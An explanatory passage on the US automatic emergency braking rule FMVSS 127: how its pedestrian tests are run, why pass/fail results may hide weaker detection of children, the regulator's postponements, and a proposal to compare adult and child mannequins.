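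Vehicle tests hold conditions fixed. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, requires new cars to brake for a pedestrian mannequin without touching it, in daylight and in darkness. Darkness matters because 77% of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The tests take place on a dry, nearly level track without rain or fog, partly because NHTSA could not reproduce such weather precisely. The crossing tests use adult and child mannequins, according to the equipment maker 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*.

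Passing these tests is weak evidence about a gap in detection, because the result is pass or fail and the regulator judges the whole car. A carmaker asked NHTSA to set requirements for the sensors and software separately, and NHTSA refused, noting that a manufacturer may combine weaker perception with stronger brakes. A car could therefore detect a child later than an adult and still stop in time on a dry track, but fail to stop in time on a wet road.

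The tests have also been delayed. Shepardson (2025) reported that NHTSA had postponed adding pedestrian braking to its new-car ratings until the 2027 model year. In November 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline for the braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. Perez (2026) quotes the agency's head as saying that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. A safety group called the delay unnecessary.

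The regulator could compare adult and child mannequins in the same scenes, on the same track, at little extra cost. It would run both through every scenario, in daylight and in darkness, and publish the highest speed at which the car avoided each mannequin.
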